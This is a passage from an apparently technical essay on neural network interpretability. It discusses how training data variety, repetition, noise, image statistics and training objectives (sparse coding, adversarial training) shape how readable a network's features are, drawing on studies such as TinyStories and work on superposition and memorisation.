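More varied data can also make one particular mechanism harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests how easily interpretability methods reveal quirks that researchers have deliberately trained into language models. Changing how the training data was produced altered the results substantially, even when the quirk was equally strong. Quirks learned from synthetic text were consistently harder to find than those learned from other text. The paper also cites earlier evidence that mixing in unrelated data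 hides a quirk, even at one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones. These tests measure how far a single trained behaviour stands out, whereas Hilton's team asked whether typical features make sense, so variety could well make typical features easier to understand while making a single behaviour harder to find.

### Storing examples in place of features

The diversity hypothesis does not specify what an overfitted feature looks like. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, offer an answer using the toy network that represents many rare features in a few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had trained that network on an endless supply of new examples. Henighan and colleagues instead trained it on a fixed set of T examples for 50,000 passes. Each of the 10,000 possible features was present in about one example in a thousand, so a typical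 example contained ten. The network had to compress each example to two numbers and then rebuild it.

When the network was trained on few examples, the directions W_i that represented the features were scattered irregularly, but the compressed examples, h_i = W X_i, formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. The network had stored each training example in superposition, as if it were a feature. This works because a straight line can separate any corner of the polygon from the others, and so can a ReLU with the right threshold. In principle, two dimensions can hold any number of examples this way if the examples have almost nothing in common and the computer has enough numerical precision.

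Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the space each example had to itself:

D_i = |h_i|² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

where ĥ_i is h_i scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all the examples, including *i*. An example with a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others, has a dimensionality of 1. In a pentagon with sides of equal length, the squared cosines between one corner and all five corners are 1, 0.095, 0.095, 0.655 and 0.655. These add up to 2.5, so each example has a dimensionality of 0.4, or two dimensions shared among five. Putting the feature directions W_i in place of h_i gives the dimensionality of a feature.

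With up to about 1,000 examples, each example took up its expected 2/T of a dimension and the features took up almost none. Above about 10,000, the network represented five features in a pentagon and mostly left out the other 9,995. Each of the five took up notably less than 0.4 of a dimension, probably because the small contributions of all the others add up in the denominator of the formula. In between, neither the examples nor the features formed a clean pattern. As the training set grew, the error on new examples rose before it fell, an effect called double descent.

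This is a concrete version of Olah's idea that overfitting might cause superposition. Someone looking for general features in the small-data network would find a mess, even though the network had a simple structure. The mess also seems less fundamental, because someone who knows the training examples can see the polygon.

The messy results in the middle range later proved to come from a failure of training. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan tried many learning rates and found that memorisation gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Above about 1,000 examples, too many overlap for the network to store each one exactly, so the best solution increasingly stores clusters of similar examples. They expect such training failures to be much less common in realistic networks, which have more than two dimensions.

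### How often a feature has to appear

In a comment that Henighan and colleagues published with their paper, Jermyn asked what determines when the network switches from examples to features. Changing the weight decay made no difference. Changing how rare the features were did, and the switch came when each feature had appeared about ten times:

T · p ≈ 10

where *p* is the chance that a feature is present in an example. With *p* at one in a thousand, that means about 10,000 examples. Hobbhahn repeated the experiment with features ten times as common and found double descent at training sets a tenth of the size, as the formula predicts. The pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions.

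Learning features gives a lower training loss than memorisation only once the training set reaches 500,000 examples, when each feature has appeared about 500 times. Jermyn's figure of ten therefore describes when an ordinary training run switched to learning features, well before that became the better solution for the training set.

If ten appearances were also enough for real networks, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 could learn only features present in at least one image in 5,000. For ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, the threshold would be one in 120,000. The CIFAR-10 classifier would have to memorize the individual images containing rarer features or not learn those features at all. These thresholds are rough because a feature can appear many times in one photograph and real features rarely occur independently.

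Jermyn also repeated single examples within a training set large enough for the network to learn features. Storing one feature improves the rebuilding of every example that contains it, which is T·p examples. Storing one whole example improves all of its N·p features, but only on its R copies, where N is the number of possible features. Ignoring constant factors, the two are equally worthwhile when

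T · p = R · N · p, or R = T / N

With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, that is three copies. In the experiment, two or three copies of an example changed little, but an example with five copies replaced one of the five features in the pentagon. When several examples had enough copies, they replaced all five features. So a few repeated examples can damage a network's features even when the rest of its training data is varied.

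### Looking for memorised digits

Olah took the idea to a real classifier, an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. This is the kind of network that Olah had found very hard to understand. Nobody knows its features, but its training examples are known, so Olah could measure how far each digit had a direction to itself. Because a memorised digit probably activates some general features too, the measure uses whichever direction *v* isolates the digit best:

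D*_i = max_v (v · h_i)² / Σ_j (v · h_j)²

If all 512 neurons are in use, these values add up to 512, so the average over 60,000 digits is about 0.009. Most digits had roughly the same value. A few digits had almost 100 times the typical value, close to the maximum of 1, and these digits tended to look strange. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorised them as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

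Hobbhahn reproduced the result and found reasons for caution. Training the network from random weights hardly changed the values, so an odd-looking digit may produce odd activations in any network, whether or not the network has memorised it. Hobbhahn had also expected training images that the network got wrong to have low values, but they were spread over the whole range.

Even if the measure does detect memorisation, it picks out only a small minority of digits, which doesn't fit well with the idea that overfitting explains why a person can't follow most of the network's neurons. The other 59,000 or so digits seem to share their directions, and something else, such as the ReLUs or polysemantic neurons, would have to explain most of the difficulty.

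### Repeated text in language models

If repetition makes image networks messy, repeated text should damage a language model. Hernandez and colleagues trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each, most of them new and the rest copies of a small sample. They varied the sample's size and the number of copies.

Moderate repetition did the most harm. When 10% of the tokens came from a sample repeated about 100 times, the model with 800 million parameters performed nearly as badly as one with 340 million. Repeating a larger sample a few times, or a tiny one thousands of times, did much less damage. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't memorise the larger sample and needs little of its capacity to memorise the tiny one, but that it can memorise a sample of intermediate size by using a large part of its capacity.

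A short calculation shows why training would accept such a bad bargain. The larger model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one with half as many parameters has about 2.2. Suppose that memorising the repeated 10% reduces its loss to zero but costs the model half its capacity. The average training loss becomes

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly lower than 2.0. The training loss improves while the model gets worse at everything new.

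Repeated training data harmed copying far more than general prediction. Hernandez and colleagues tested models on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book repeated 11 times, which is easy to predict with a working induction head. With only 3% repeated data in training, some models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, although their loss on ordinary text was no worse than that of a model about 15% smaller. Their scores for attending to the right earlier token also fell, which was equivalent to losing between a third and a half of their parameters, depending on which of the paper's figures is used.

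They also looked at one- and two-layer attention-only models, the kind whose weights Elhage and colleagues had interpreted. The table shows the probability each model assigned to the correct token in the same paragraph.

| Model | Correct token | Trained on unique text | Trained with repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | "ters" after "Pot", in the last three uses of "Potters" | over 97% | under 4% |
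| Two layers | "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% |
| Two layers | "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% |
| Two layers | "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

These are among the most extreme cases. The two-layer model trained with repeated text was slightly better on a few names. Another two-layer model was trained on data of which half was repeated, and it showed no improvement with extra copies of the paragraph. In that model, a head that had learned skip-trigrams seemed to have replaced the induction head.

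The induction head, the best-understood mechanism in small transformers, therefore depends partly on the training data. If Elhage and colleagues had trained their models on a small, much-repeated collection of text, they might have found weaker induction heads or none. They could still have multiplied out the weights, but the resulting tables might have held more memorised passages and fewer general rules. Hernandez and colleagues did not test whether people found the models damaged by repeated data harder to interpret. They looked for signs that the induction head had become less active or that other heads were interfering with it, and found no clear evidence of either.

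Some kinds of repetition are useful. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studies a task in which a model must learn to attend to the one relevant token in a long sequence. Repeating that token within a sequence or across many training sequences helped this attention develop. Both kinds of repetition occur naturally in text, where a name comes up several times on a page and a well-known person in many documents. Induction heads can't be learned from text in which no sequence recurs. They seem to need many different things to repeat within a context, while repeating a few whole documents across training does harm.

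Nanda pointed out that exact repeats in text make it harder to distinguish memorising from generalising. A model that can recite a Bible verse has learned something true about its data, because new documents will quote the verse too. Olah agreed, and said a language model ought to memorise such passages. A classifier gains nothing comparable from memorising the pixels of one CIFAR photograph, since no new photograph will contain them.

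### Noise as a substitute for more images

Adding random noise to an image makes each pass through a small dataset slightly different, so it might reduce overfitting without any new images. Bricken and colleagues tested what noise does to individual neurons. Their main network had one hidden layer of up to 10,000 neurons. It received CIFAR-10 images with added noise ε and had to rebuild the clean versions:

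h = ReLU( W_e (x + ε) + b_e )

x′ = W_d h + b_d

L = Σ_x |x − x′|²

This loss doesn't reward inactive neurons, but as the noise increased, fewer neurons were active for any one image. With enough noise, many neurons became edge filters, which respond to a short edge at one position and angle. Others responded to a small spot that contrasted with its surroundings. Both kinds also occur in the visual systems of animals.

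This happens because of the ReLU. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise that reaches a neuron. If the neuron's input without noise is exactly zero, noise pushes the input above zero half the time, and the neuron's average output is 0.40*s* when it should be zero. If the input is lower by *s*, the average falls to 0.08*s*, and at 2*s* below zero it is less than 0.01*s*. A neuron therefore passes on the least error if its input is far below zero most of the time and well above zero when the pattern it detects is present. Larger weights alone would not help, because they amplify the noise equally. The neuron has to match a pattern that is strong in some images and absent from most, as edges are. Noise also penalises two active neurons for having similar weights, which encourages each to specialise.

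The dataset was the same 50,000 images throughout, so a small image dataset contains enough information for a network to learn clean, local filters. Whether it learns them seems to depend on whether training favors them. This agrees with work on bilinear networks, where training with noise produced strokes instead of scattered pixels.

The benefits of noise varied with the network. In small GPT-2-style transformers with three layers, one level of noise reduced the share of active neurons in the second layer from 18% to 2%. The effect lasted after Bricken and colleagues turned the noise off, and the models predicted text as well as before. An AlexNet trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images classified about 62% of new images correctly after 2,000 further passes without noise, compared with 82% for the ordinary version. Many of its neurons had stopped responding to anything, but preventing this did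 not restore the accuracy. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the convolutional layers are to blame. Noise therefore worked worst in a convnet, the type of network that has been harder to interpret. No one rated how interpretable the neurons in these experiments were, and a neuron that is rarely active can still respond to several unrelated things.

### Edges and local filters

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, looked for the statistical property of images that makes a network learn local filters. They used a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each connected to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image, so its design did not favour nearby pixels as a convnet's does.

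The images were artificial. Each began as smooth random variation *z* in which nearby pixels had similar values. The researchers then sharpened it:

x = ψ(g · z) / Z(g)

The function ψ levels off at high and low values, so a large *g* pushes most pixels towards black or white and creates sharp edges. Z(g) keeps the overall contrast constant. The network had to tell images with fine blotches from images with coarse ones. It received a new image at every step, so it could not memorise them.

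For comparison, Ingrosso and Goldt made a second set of images with the same covariance, so every pair of pixels was related as strongly as before. These images were Gaussian, so the relations between pairs determined the rest of their statistical structure. They looked blurred, with no sharp edges.

To measure how local a neuron's weights were, the researchers used the ratio

IPR(w) = Σ_i w_i⁴ / (Σ_i w_i²)²

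This measure is 1 if a neuron has a single nonzero weight and 1/784, or about 0.001, if all 784 weights are equally large. On the images with edges, about half the neurons became local, each with large weights in one small region. Together these neurons covered the image, and in a one-dimensional version of the task they closely resembled the filters of a convnet. The other half learned wave patterns across the whole image. On the Gaussian images, every neuron learned waves, and the network was only slightly less accurate.

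The waves arise because, in both sets of images, the covariance between two pixels depends only on the distance between them, not on their location. The patterns that best summarise such a covariance are waves across the whole image. Edges show up only in relations among more pixels, such as the average product of four of them. Fourth-order averages differ even for a single pixel. If its value is always 1 or −1, the average of its fourth power is 1, whereas a Gaussian pixel with the same variance has an average of 3. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the fourth-order part from a simplified model of one neuron, its weights no longer became local.

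The network learned these statistics in order. Early in training, its error was the same for both sets of images, and the errors separated at about the time the local filters formed. Estimating fourth-order relations also takes a lot of data. One experiment used 40 million images of 20 by 20 pixels, or 100,000 images per pixel, while MNIST has about 77 per pixel. This may be one reason an ordinary MNIST network with a hidden layer has so few weight patterns that look like part of a digit. However, real digits are much simpler than random blotches and might need fewer examples.

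*A Single Model Explains both Visual and Auditory Precortical Coding* (2016) qualifies the result. Its algorithm learned essentially the same filters from pink noise as from photographs. Pink noise has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural scenes but no other structure, so the relationships between pairs of pixels were enough to produce the filters. The algorithm learns a compact code for small patches rather than classifying images, and it limits how many weights each filter uses. Local filters can therefore emerge without edges in the training data, although edges were necessary in a classifier that had no other reason to learn such filters.

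Photographs already contain many edges, so they don't need to be made more like text for this purpose. Most convnets also have local filters by design. A local filter isn't necessarily easier to understand than a wave, which a person can describe by its direction and frequency. The experiment shows that two datasets can be equally easy to classify and still produce entirely different features in the same network.

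### Images that come in bursts

Text has two further statistical properties that ordinary image datasets lack. Words come in bursts, so a rare name often appears several times on one page and then not again for thousands of pages. Word frequencies are also very uneven, with a few common words and many rare ones. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built image datasets with these properties in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*.

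The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A 12-layer transformer received eight characters, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could recall the label from its weights or copy it from the sequence. A second character also appeared three times, so guessing the most frequent label would not work. In the other sequences, the characters were chosen at random.

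Chan and colleagues then tested the two methods separately. For copying, they used characters the model had never seen and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the sequence. For recall, they used familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

More bursty sequences led to more copying and less recall. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by adding rotated and mirrored versions, had the same effect. The model needed both burstiness and many rare characters before it learned to copy. Giving characters several possible labels also encouraged copying, as did using drawings by different people instead of one fixed picture of each character. Chan and colleagues had not expected the varied drawings to increase copying. The variation made characters harder to recognise by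 either copying or recall, but it hindered recall more.

In these experiments, models that copied well were poor at recall. Uneven frequencies allowed both. Chan and colleagues made the probability of the character with frequency rank *x* proportional to

1 / x^α

When α was 0, all characters were equally common, and the model only copied. With a high α, it only recalled the common ones. At about 1, it did both well. With 12,800 characters and an α of 1, the ten most common make up about 29% of the data, which is enough for the model to learn them, while the many rare characters still make copying useful. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1, although Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and expect the best value to depend on how the model is trained.

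Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time into a fixed-size memory, never learned to copy when trained on the same data, even with the number of layers and parameters matched. Learning to copy required both suitable data statistics and a suitable architecture.

This experiment is the closest anyone has come to giving images the statistics of language, and it produced an ability typical of language models. The natural mechanism would be something like an induction head, which finds an earlier drawing of the same character and copies the label that followed. But Chan and colleagues measured only the model's behaviour and did not examine its attention heads. They also passed each image through a ResNet before it reached the transformer, so a convnet did the hard part of recognising each character. Even if a two-layer attention-only version formed clean induction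 heads, a person could read its weights only from the ResNet's output onwards. An ordinary image classifier could not learn this ability because it processes one image at a time and has no earlier examples to copy from.

Uneven data may also make a network's circuits harder to pin down. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small networks on 100 distributions, with entropies between 0.8 and 2.0 bits. Four equally common cases have an entropy of 2 bits, and lower values mean that some cases are more common than others. The researchers then searched for every circuit that could account for a network's behaviour. Each one-bit drop in entropy was associated with about 326 more circuits, although each circuit had fewer possible interpretations. The number of algorithms that fitted the network as a whole did not change significantly. A neat circuit found in a network trained on very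 uneven data may therefore be only one of many that explain the same behaviour.

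## The training objective and how much of the task a small model can do

Olah's first explanation for the valley, before he suggested overfitting or superposition, was that weak models use muddled heuristics in place of the right concepts. A one-layer transformer is also a weak model, so if this explanation is right, something else must make the transformer's heuristics readable. That may be the training objective, because next-token prediction includes many easy parts that a weak model can get entirely right.

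### Easy predictions and long chains

*Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* applies the weak-model theory to text. For example, GPT-2 may be too small to represent "cheese" and the French "fromage" as the same concept, while a larger model might manage it. A model without the shared concept has to learn separately what tends to follow each word. This wastes weights, but both sets of associations can be correct and readable to a person, so a description of the model becomes longer but not more confused.

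Separate lists are useful to the model because the training loss is an average over tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log p( t_{i+1} | t_1, …, t_i )

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. Getting the odds right after "Barack" lowers the loss, however badly the model predicts the rest of the paragraph. The same goes for copying a name that appeared earlier. A weak model can learn these parts of the task and leave the others alone.

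A class label gives feedback only at the end of a longer chain of steps. To recognise a 5 from its parts, a network has to detect strokes, work out how they are arranged and compare the result with ten digits. A detector for the horizontal stroke at the top lowers the loss only if later weights use its output. Many 7s have the same stroke, so those weights also have to combine that output with evidence from the lower half of the image.

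The difference is one of degree, because parts of image classification are easy too. An MNIST network with no hidden layer classifies about nine digits in ten correctly, and BagNets recognise a tench partly by the angler's fingers. But each image heuristic adds to or subtracts from the same few class scores, so explaining one answer means weighing all the heuristics together. In a bigram table, by contrast, the entries for "Barack" have no effect on predictions after "keep".

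"Weak" is also a doubtful description of MNIST networks with one hidden layer, which typically classify about 98% of new digits correctly. Olah's explanation could still hold if they reach that accuracy without the right concepts. However, the bilinear networks that Pearce and colleagues studied also had one hidden layer and similar accuracy, and after training with noise their weights contained recognisable strokes. A bilinear layer may represent strokes more efficiently than a ReLU layer does, but the result still suggests that a lack of capacity is not the main reason an ordinary MNIST network is hard to interpret.

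### Counting the bits in the targets

The two objectives also differ in how much information each training example provides. A label chosen from *n* equally likely answers carries log₂ *n* bits, so an MNIST label carries at most 3.3 bits. The table compares this with other training sets.

| Training set | Targets | Bits per target, at most | Total bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | about 3,800 answers | 6.8 | 26,000 |
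| MNIST | 60,000 labels | 3.3 | 199,000 |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million labels | 10.0 | 12 million |
| Text with a vocabulary of 50,000 | 100 billion tokens | 15.6 | 1.6 trillion |

The figure for text is too high, since much of any text is predictable. The 800-million-parameter model of Hernandez and colleagues reached a loss of about 2.0 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. At that rate, 100 billion tokens still carry 290 billion bits, which is over a million times as many as MNIST's labels carry and about 360 for each of the model's weights. MNIST's labels provide only half a bit per weight for a network with 400,000 weights, so they leave a great deal of freedom in how the network arrives at its answers.

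Yet the amount of supervision can't be decisive. Nanda's addition model had about an eighth as many bits to learn from as an MNIST network, and it was trained only on the final answer, just as a classifier is trained only on the class label. It still learned a clean trigonometric method. AlexNet has about 0.2 bits of supervision per weight, less than the MNIST network, but Olah found it clearer. In *Network Dissection*, self-supervised networks had few object detectors, so richer training targets didn't help much there.

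The addition model had more than enough capacity for a simple rule that covers the whole task. Casper's small convnet also had enough capacity for its task, which had one-bit labels and a rule that amounts to comparing an image with a template. Researchers could work out what both networks did. This suggests that interpretability depends more on how much of its task a network can do properly than on how many bits its targets contain.

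### Children's stories as a test

Simplifying the language is one way to give a small language model a task it can do. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short stories that a child of three or four would understand. These models tend to repeat themselves when they write many stories, so each prompt required the story to use a verb, a noun and an adjective chosen at random from a list of about 1,500 basic words. Many prompts also required a feature such as a plot twist or a bad ending.

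A story has about 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000, so each token carries at most 13.3 bits. At that maximum, 38 stories provide as many bits of supervision as all of MNIST's labels. If we count only the 1.7 bits per token that the best of these models could not predict, the number rises to about 290 stories.

Eldan and Li trained transformers of many sizes on the stories. GPT-4 then graded the models' completions of about 50 story openings on a scale of 1 to 10, with separate grades for grammar and for consistency with the opening.

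| Model | Loss | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 64 dimensions (1 million parameters) | 2.08 | 6.14 | 4.45 |
| 8 layers, 128 dimensions | 1.65 | 7.23 | 7.10 |
| 1 layer, 1,024 dimensions | 1.49 | 7.77 | 7.47 |
| 8 layers, 768 dimensions | 1.18 | 8.62 | 9.34 |
| GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) | – | 6.43 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | – | 8.75 | 9.93 |

A model with a single layer continued the openings of children's stories better than GPT-2, a much larger model trained on web pages. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-2, which had to learn many other kinds of text, but it shows how much a small model's weakness depends on what the model has to learn.

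The small models also did some parts of the task well and others badly, as one would expect if the parts are separable. In one test, a girl named Lucy is stuck on top of a wall after her ladder has fallen. The one-layer model wrote a grammatical continuation that made no sense, in which Lucy climbed the ladder and rescued Lucy. The same model answered some factual questions correctly but failed every test of tracking context. The model with eight layers and 64 dimensions passed several of the context tests but none of the factual ones.

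Most of the four- and five-word sequences the models wrote appear nowhere in their training stories, so the models were not simply reciting those stories. But Eldan and Li couldn't rule out that the models reused whole plots with new details.

To see how a one-layer model works, Eldan and Li plotted the attention of its 16 heads on a story about Tom, Lucy and a lost banana. Several heads attended to tokens at a fixed distance, which differed from head to head. Others depended on meaning. In one head, "the" and "a" attended to "banana", in another they attended to "park", and in a third most words attended to the two names. They suggest that the distance heads help to predict small grammatical words and the other heads help to predict the story's people and things. That is plausible, but attention patterns alone don't establish it. In the head that attended to "banana", even the "the" before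 "park" did so, and the model still wrote "park". An explanation would need to include what each head outputs, as the OV tables do for attention-only models, and would also have to account for this model's MLP layer.

Eldan and Li compared neurons in their one-million-parameter model with neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They ran 20 stories through each model and looked at the tokens that activated a given neuron most strongly. In the small model's second-to-last layer, the first neuron responded to pronouns used as sentence subjects and the second to actions, such as "pushed" and "kicked". The first neuron in another layer responded only to adjectives. The neuron with the largest activation anywhere in the model responded when a story introduced its main character. The two neurons they examined in GPT-2 XL had no apparent role.

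Six neurons is a small sample. Suppose that 35% of the neurons in each model were interpretable, as in the blinded ratings of standard language models. Two neurons from GPT-2 XL would then both be unclear 42% of the time, so finding both unclear is almost no evidence about that model. Three arbitrary neurons from the small model would all be clear only 4% of the time, so finding all three clear is mild evidence that its neurons are clearer. (Eldan and Li chose the fourth for its activation, so it was not arbitrary.) However, they knew which model each neuron came from.

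The choice of text and layers also put GPT-2 XL at a disadvantage. Its neurons came from about a quarter of the way through the network, while the small model's came from near the end. The 20 stories contain about 8,000 tokens of simple English, so a neuron that responds to legal terms or computer code would have shown only weak, incidental activations. Eldan and Li call the evidence preliminary.

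If the difference is real, size alone probably doesn't explain it, because the share of interpretable neurons hardly changed with size when the models were all trained on ordinary text. One explanation, from Olah's theory, is that the small model had enough capacity for the concepts in children's stories. Another, from superposition, is that such stories involve fewer features, so fewer of them have to share neurons. Training one copy of a small transformer on web text and another on stories, then rating their neurons blind, would show whether the data matters. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also have to find out whether the copy trained on web text has muddled features or clear ones that share neurons.

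### All of a small model or part of a large one

A sceptic could still object that tiny transformers are easy to understand only because they do so little. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives this view some support. Its five-layer model, trained on the same children's stories, has neurons for surface patterns of grammar, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions. According to the paper, abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world are beyond a model of this scale. The features that are hardest to describe may therefore be missing.

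This is why one commenter on the forum wanted to plot the total ability that people can explain. Suppose people can explain 90% of a small model's ten abilities and 20% of a large model's hundred. They can explain nine abilities in the small model and twenty in the large one. As models grow, the explained fraction could keep falling while the explained total rises.

Whether the fraction or the number of abilities explained is the better measure depends on what the explanation is for. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes two uses of interpretability. One is to audit a model before its release, to check that it hasn't learned something dangerous. The fraction matters most here, because a problem could be in any unexplained part. The other is to use a model as a "microscope" and learn about the world from what the model picked up in training. The number matters more for this, so explaining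 twenty abilities out of a hundred is more useful than explaining nine out of ten.

It is also hard to measure how much of the task a small model does. Guessing uniformly among 10,000 tokens gives a loss of 9.21 nats. Training reduced this by 8.03 nats in the best model in the table and by 7.72 in the one-layer model. The one-layer model therefore achieves 96% of the best model's reduction, but anyone who reads its stories would put its share of the task far lower. Most of the reduction comes from predicting common words and set phrases, while the last few per cent includes what keeps a plot coherent, so an explanation can account for most of the reduction and still leave out most of what people care about.

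A network that does little can still be hard to interpret. An MNIST classifier does less than any of the story models, since it only sorts pictures into ten groups, yet Olah found the version with one hidden layer very hard to understand. The sceptic's reply may explain why small transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, but not why they are easier to interpret than small image classifiers.

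### Edge filters without labels

If training on class labels is part of what makes image networks hard to interpret, networks trained on a different objective should be easier to interpret. The oldest evidence comes from neuroscience. Many cells in the first visual area of a mammal's brain respond to a short edge at a particular place, angle and scale. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) showed that a single layer could learn such edge filters from photographs without labels.

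Their method, sparse coding, rebuilds a small image I as a sum of learned pictures φ_i, each multiplied by a coefficient a_i. It minimises

E = Σ_{x,y} [ I(x, y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y) ]² + λ Σ_i S( a_i / σ )

The first term is the error over all pixels. In the second, σ sets the scale of the coefficients, and S is a penalty, such as log(1 + x²), that tends to be lower when only a few of them are used. With σ = 1, the coefficients (2, 0) have a total penalty of log 5 = 1.61, while (1.41, 1.41), which have the same total energy, have a penalty of 2 log 3 = 2.20. The penalty is therefore lower when all the energy is on one picture. If S is the absolute value, the whole expression is nearly the loss that sparse autoencoders minimise on a network's activations.

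Learning alternates between two steps. With the pictures fixed, the method adjusts the coefficients for one image until E stops falling. Then it changes the pictures slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many images.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 pictures on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, almost all the pictures were short edges, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. The mean squared error was 10% of the images' variance. When they built artificial images from components they had chosen, the method recovered those components.

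Edges are favored because they give the shortest descriptions. A small patch of a photograph often contains only one or two edges, so a single edge-shaped picture can reproduce most of it, whereas reproducing the same edge takes many waves. Principal component analysis produces waves instead of edges, and its components look the same for pink noise as for photographs.

This result fits the weak-model theory well. One layer can meet the objective, and training provides feedback on 256 pixels per patch instead of one label. The image is also a linear function of the coefficients, so each learned picture shows exactly what its coefficient adds. How the coefficients are computed is harder to see, because overlapping pictures can account for the same part of the patch, which makes their coefficients depend on each other. When Olshausen and Field tested the units with small spots of light, the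 units' responses resembled the learned pictures but were more selective.

The exact objective matters less than this might suggest. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, showed that sparse coding and several rival models reduce to much the same learning rule for a single neuron:

Δw ∝ x · f( w · x )

Each update moves a neuron's weights w towards an input x by an amount given by a function f of the neuron's response. On natural images, very different choices of f led to edge filters. These rules all favour responses that are close to zero on most patches and very large on a few, as an edge filter's are. Reversing the sign of f usually gave random patterns, and a linear f gave no edges. So the objective has to favour rare, strong responses in some way, but the edge filters otherwise come mostly from the statistics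 of photographs.

Label-free training can also produce such filters on the small images that Olah's less readable classifiers used. In *Sparse, Geometric Autoencoder Models of V1*, Huml, Tasissa and Ba (2023) trained a related network to rebuild whole CIFAR-10 images. To their surprise, it learned localised edge filters, though these were less clean than those from patches of natural scenes. Their method also penalises using learned pictures that are far from the image, so it differs from a classifier in more than its lack of labels.

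A classifier needs more than edges, though, and ordinary convnets trained on labels often learn edges in their first layer too. A single layer of sparse coding can't represent a wheel independently of its position in a photograph. Olshausen and Field left open whether similar principles explain later stages of vision, where cells respond much less linearly.

### Training against small changes

Another way to change the objective is to keep the labels and demand that the answers survive small changes to the image. Ordinary image classifiers fail this badly. An attacker can usually find a change that people barely notice but that makes the network give a wrong answer, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that do well even on the worst such change:

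min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L( θ, x + δ, y ) ]

Here L is the usual loss on an image x with label y, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. In practice, training alternates between finding a damaging change and adjusting the weights to withstand it.

Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small MNIST convnet in this way and then looked at its weights. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first layer had 32 filters, and the trained network used only three. Each of these had a single nonzero weight, so it ignored neighbouring pixels and computed

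ReLU( αx − β )

for the brightness x of one pixel. This is a threshold. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a dark pixel of 0.1 gives zero, and still gives zero after an attacker raises it to 0.4. The layer passes on three copies of the digit with different thresholds, which removes most of what an attacker can do to the background.

The second layer's weights were also sparser than in an ordinary network, and only the filters connected to the three copies mattered. The constants added to the ten class scores in the output layer varied far more than usual, in a similar pattern in two networks with different random starting points. Madry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack and that the networks had become more cautious about predicting them.

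The same architecture, trained on the same small dataset, learned a first layer that a person can describe in a sentence. This is good evidence that the objective affects how clear the features are. But when Madry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand and trained it in the ordinary way, an attack succeeded on every test image. Their description of the features was correct, but it didn't explain what makes the network robust.

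The thresholds also depend on the kind of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found them in an MNIST network trained against attacks that limited the change to each pixel, but not in networks trained against attacks that limited the total change. The thresholds defend well against many small changes without giving the network better concepts of the digits. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues also argued that no existing network, even on MNIST, made mistakes that would make sense to people. Their classifier learned how the images of each digit vary and labelled a new image with the digit that best accounted for it. To fool it, an attacker usually had to make the image look nearly ambiguous to a person.

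A network needs more capacity to withstand adversarial attacks than to do ordinary classification. On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues' smaller network fell from 92.7% to 79.4% accuracy on unaltered images after adversarial training, while a wider version fell only from 95.2% to 87.3%. Yet the first layer of the small MNIST network became simpler under this harder objective, which should have made the network more confusing if weak models always relied on tangled heuristics.

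In ImageNet networks, adversarial training has mixed effects on how easy individual neurons are to interpret. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) reports that it often led neurons to respond to fewer types of input, which should make them easier to describe. But the neurons also shifted towards smoother patterns and from objects to colours and textures, although the networks as a whole relied more on shape. Neurons for specific objects, such as dogs, might therefore be harder to find.

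### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Adversarial training makes such a difference because a class label places no limit on what kind of evidence a network uses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that people can't perceive. For a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a function f of the image a useful feature if it agrees with the label on average:

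E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst allowed change:

E[ min_{δ ∈ S} y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

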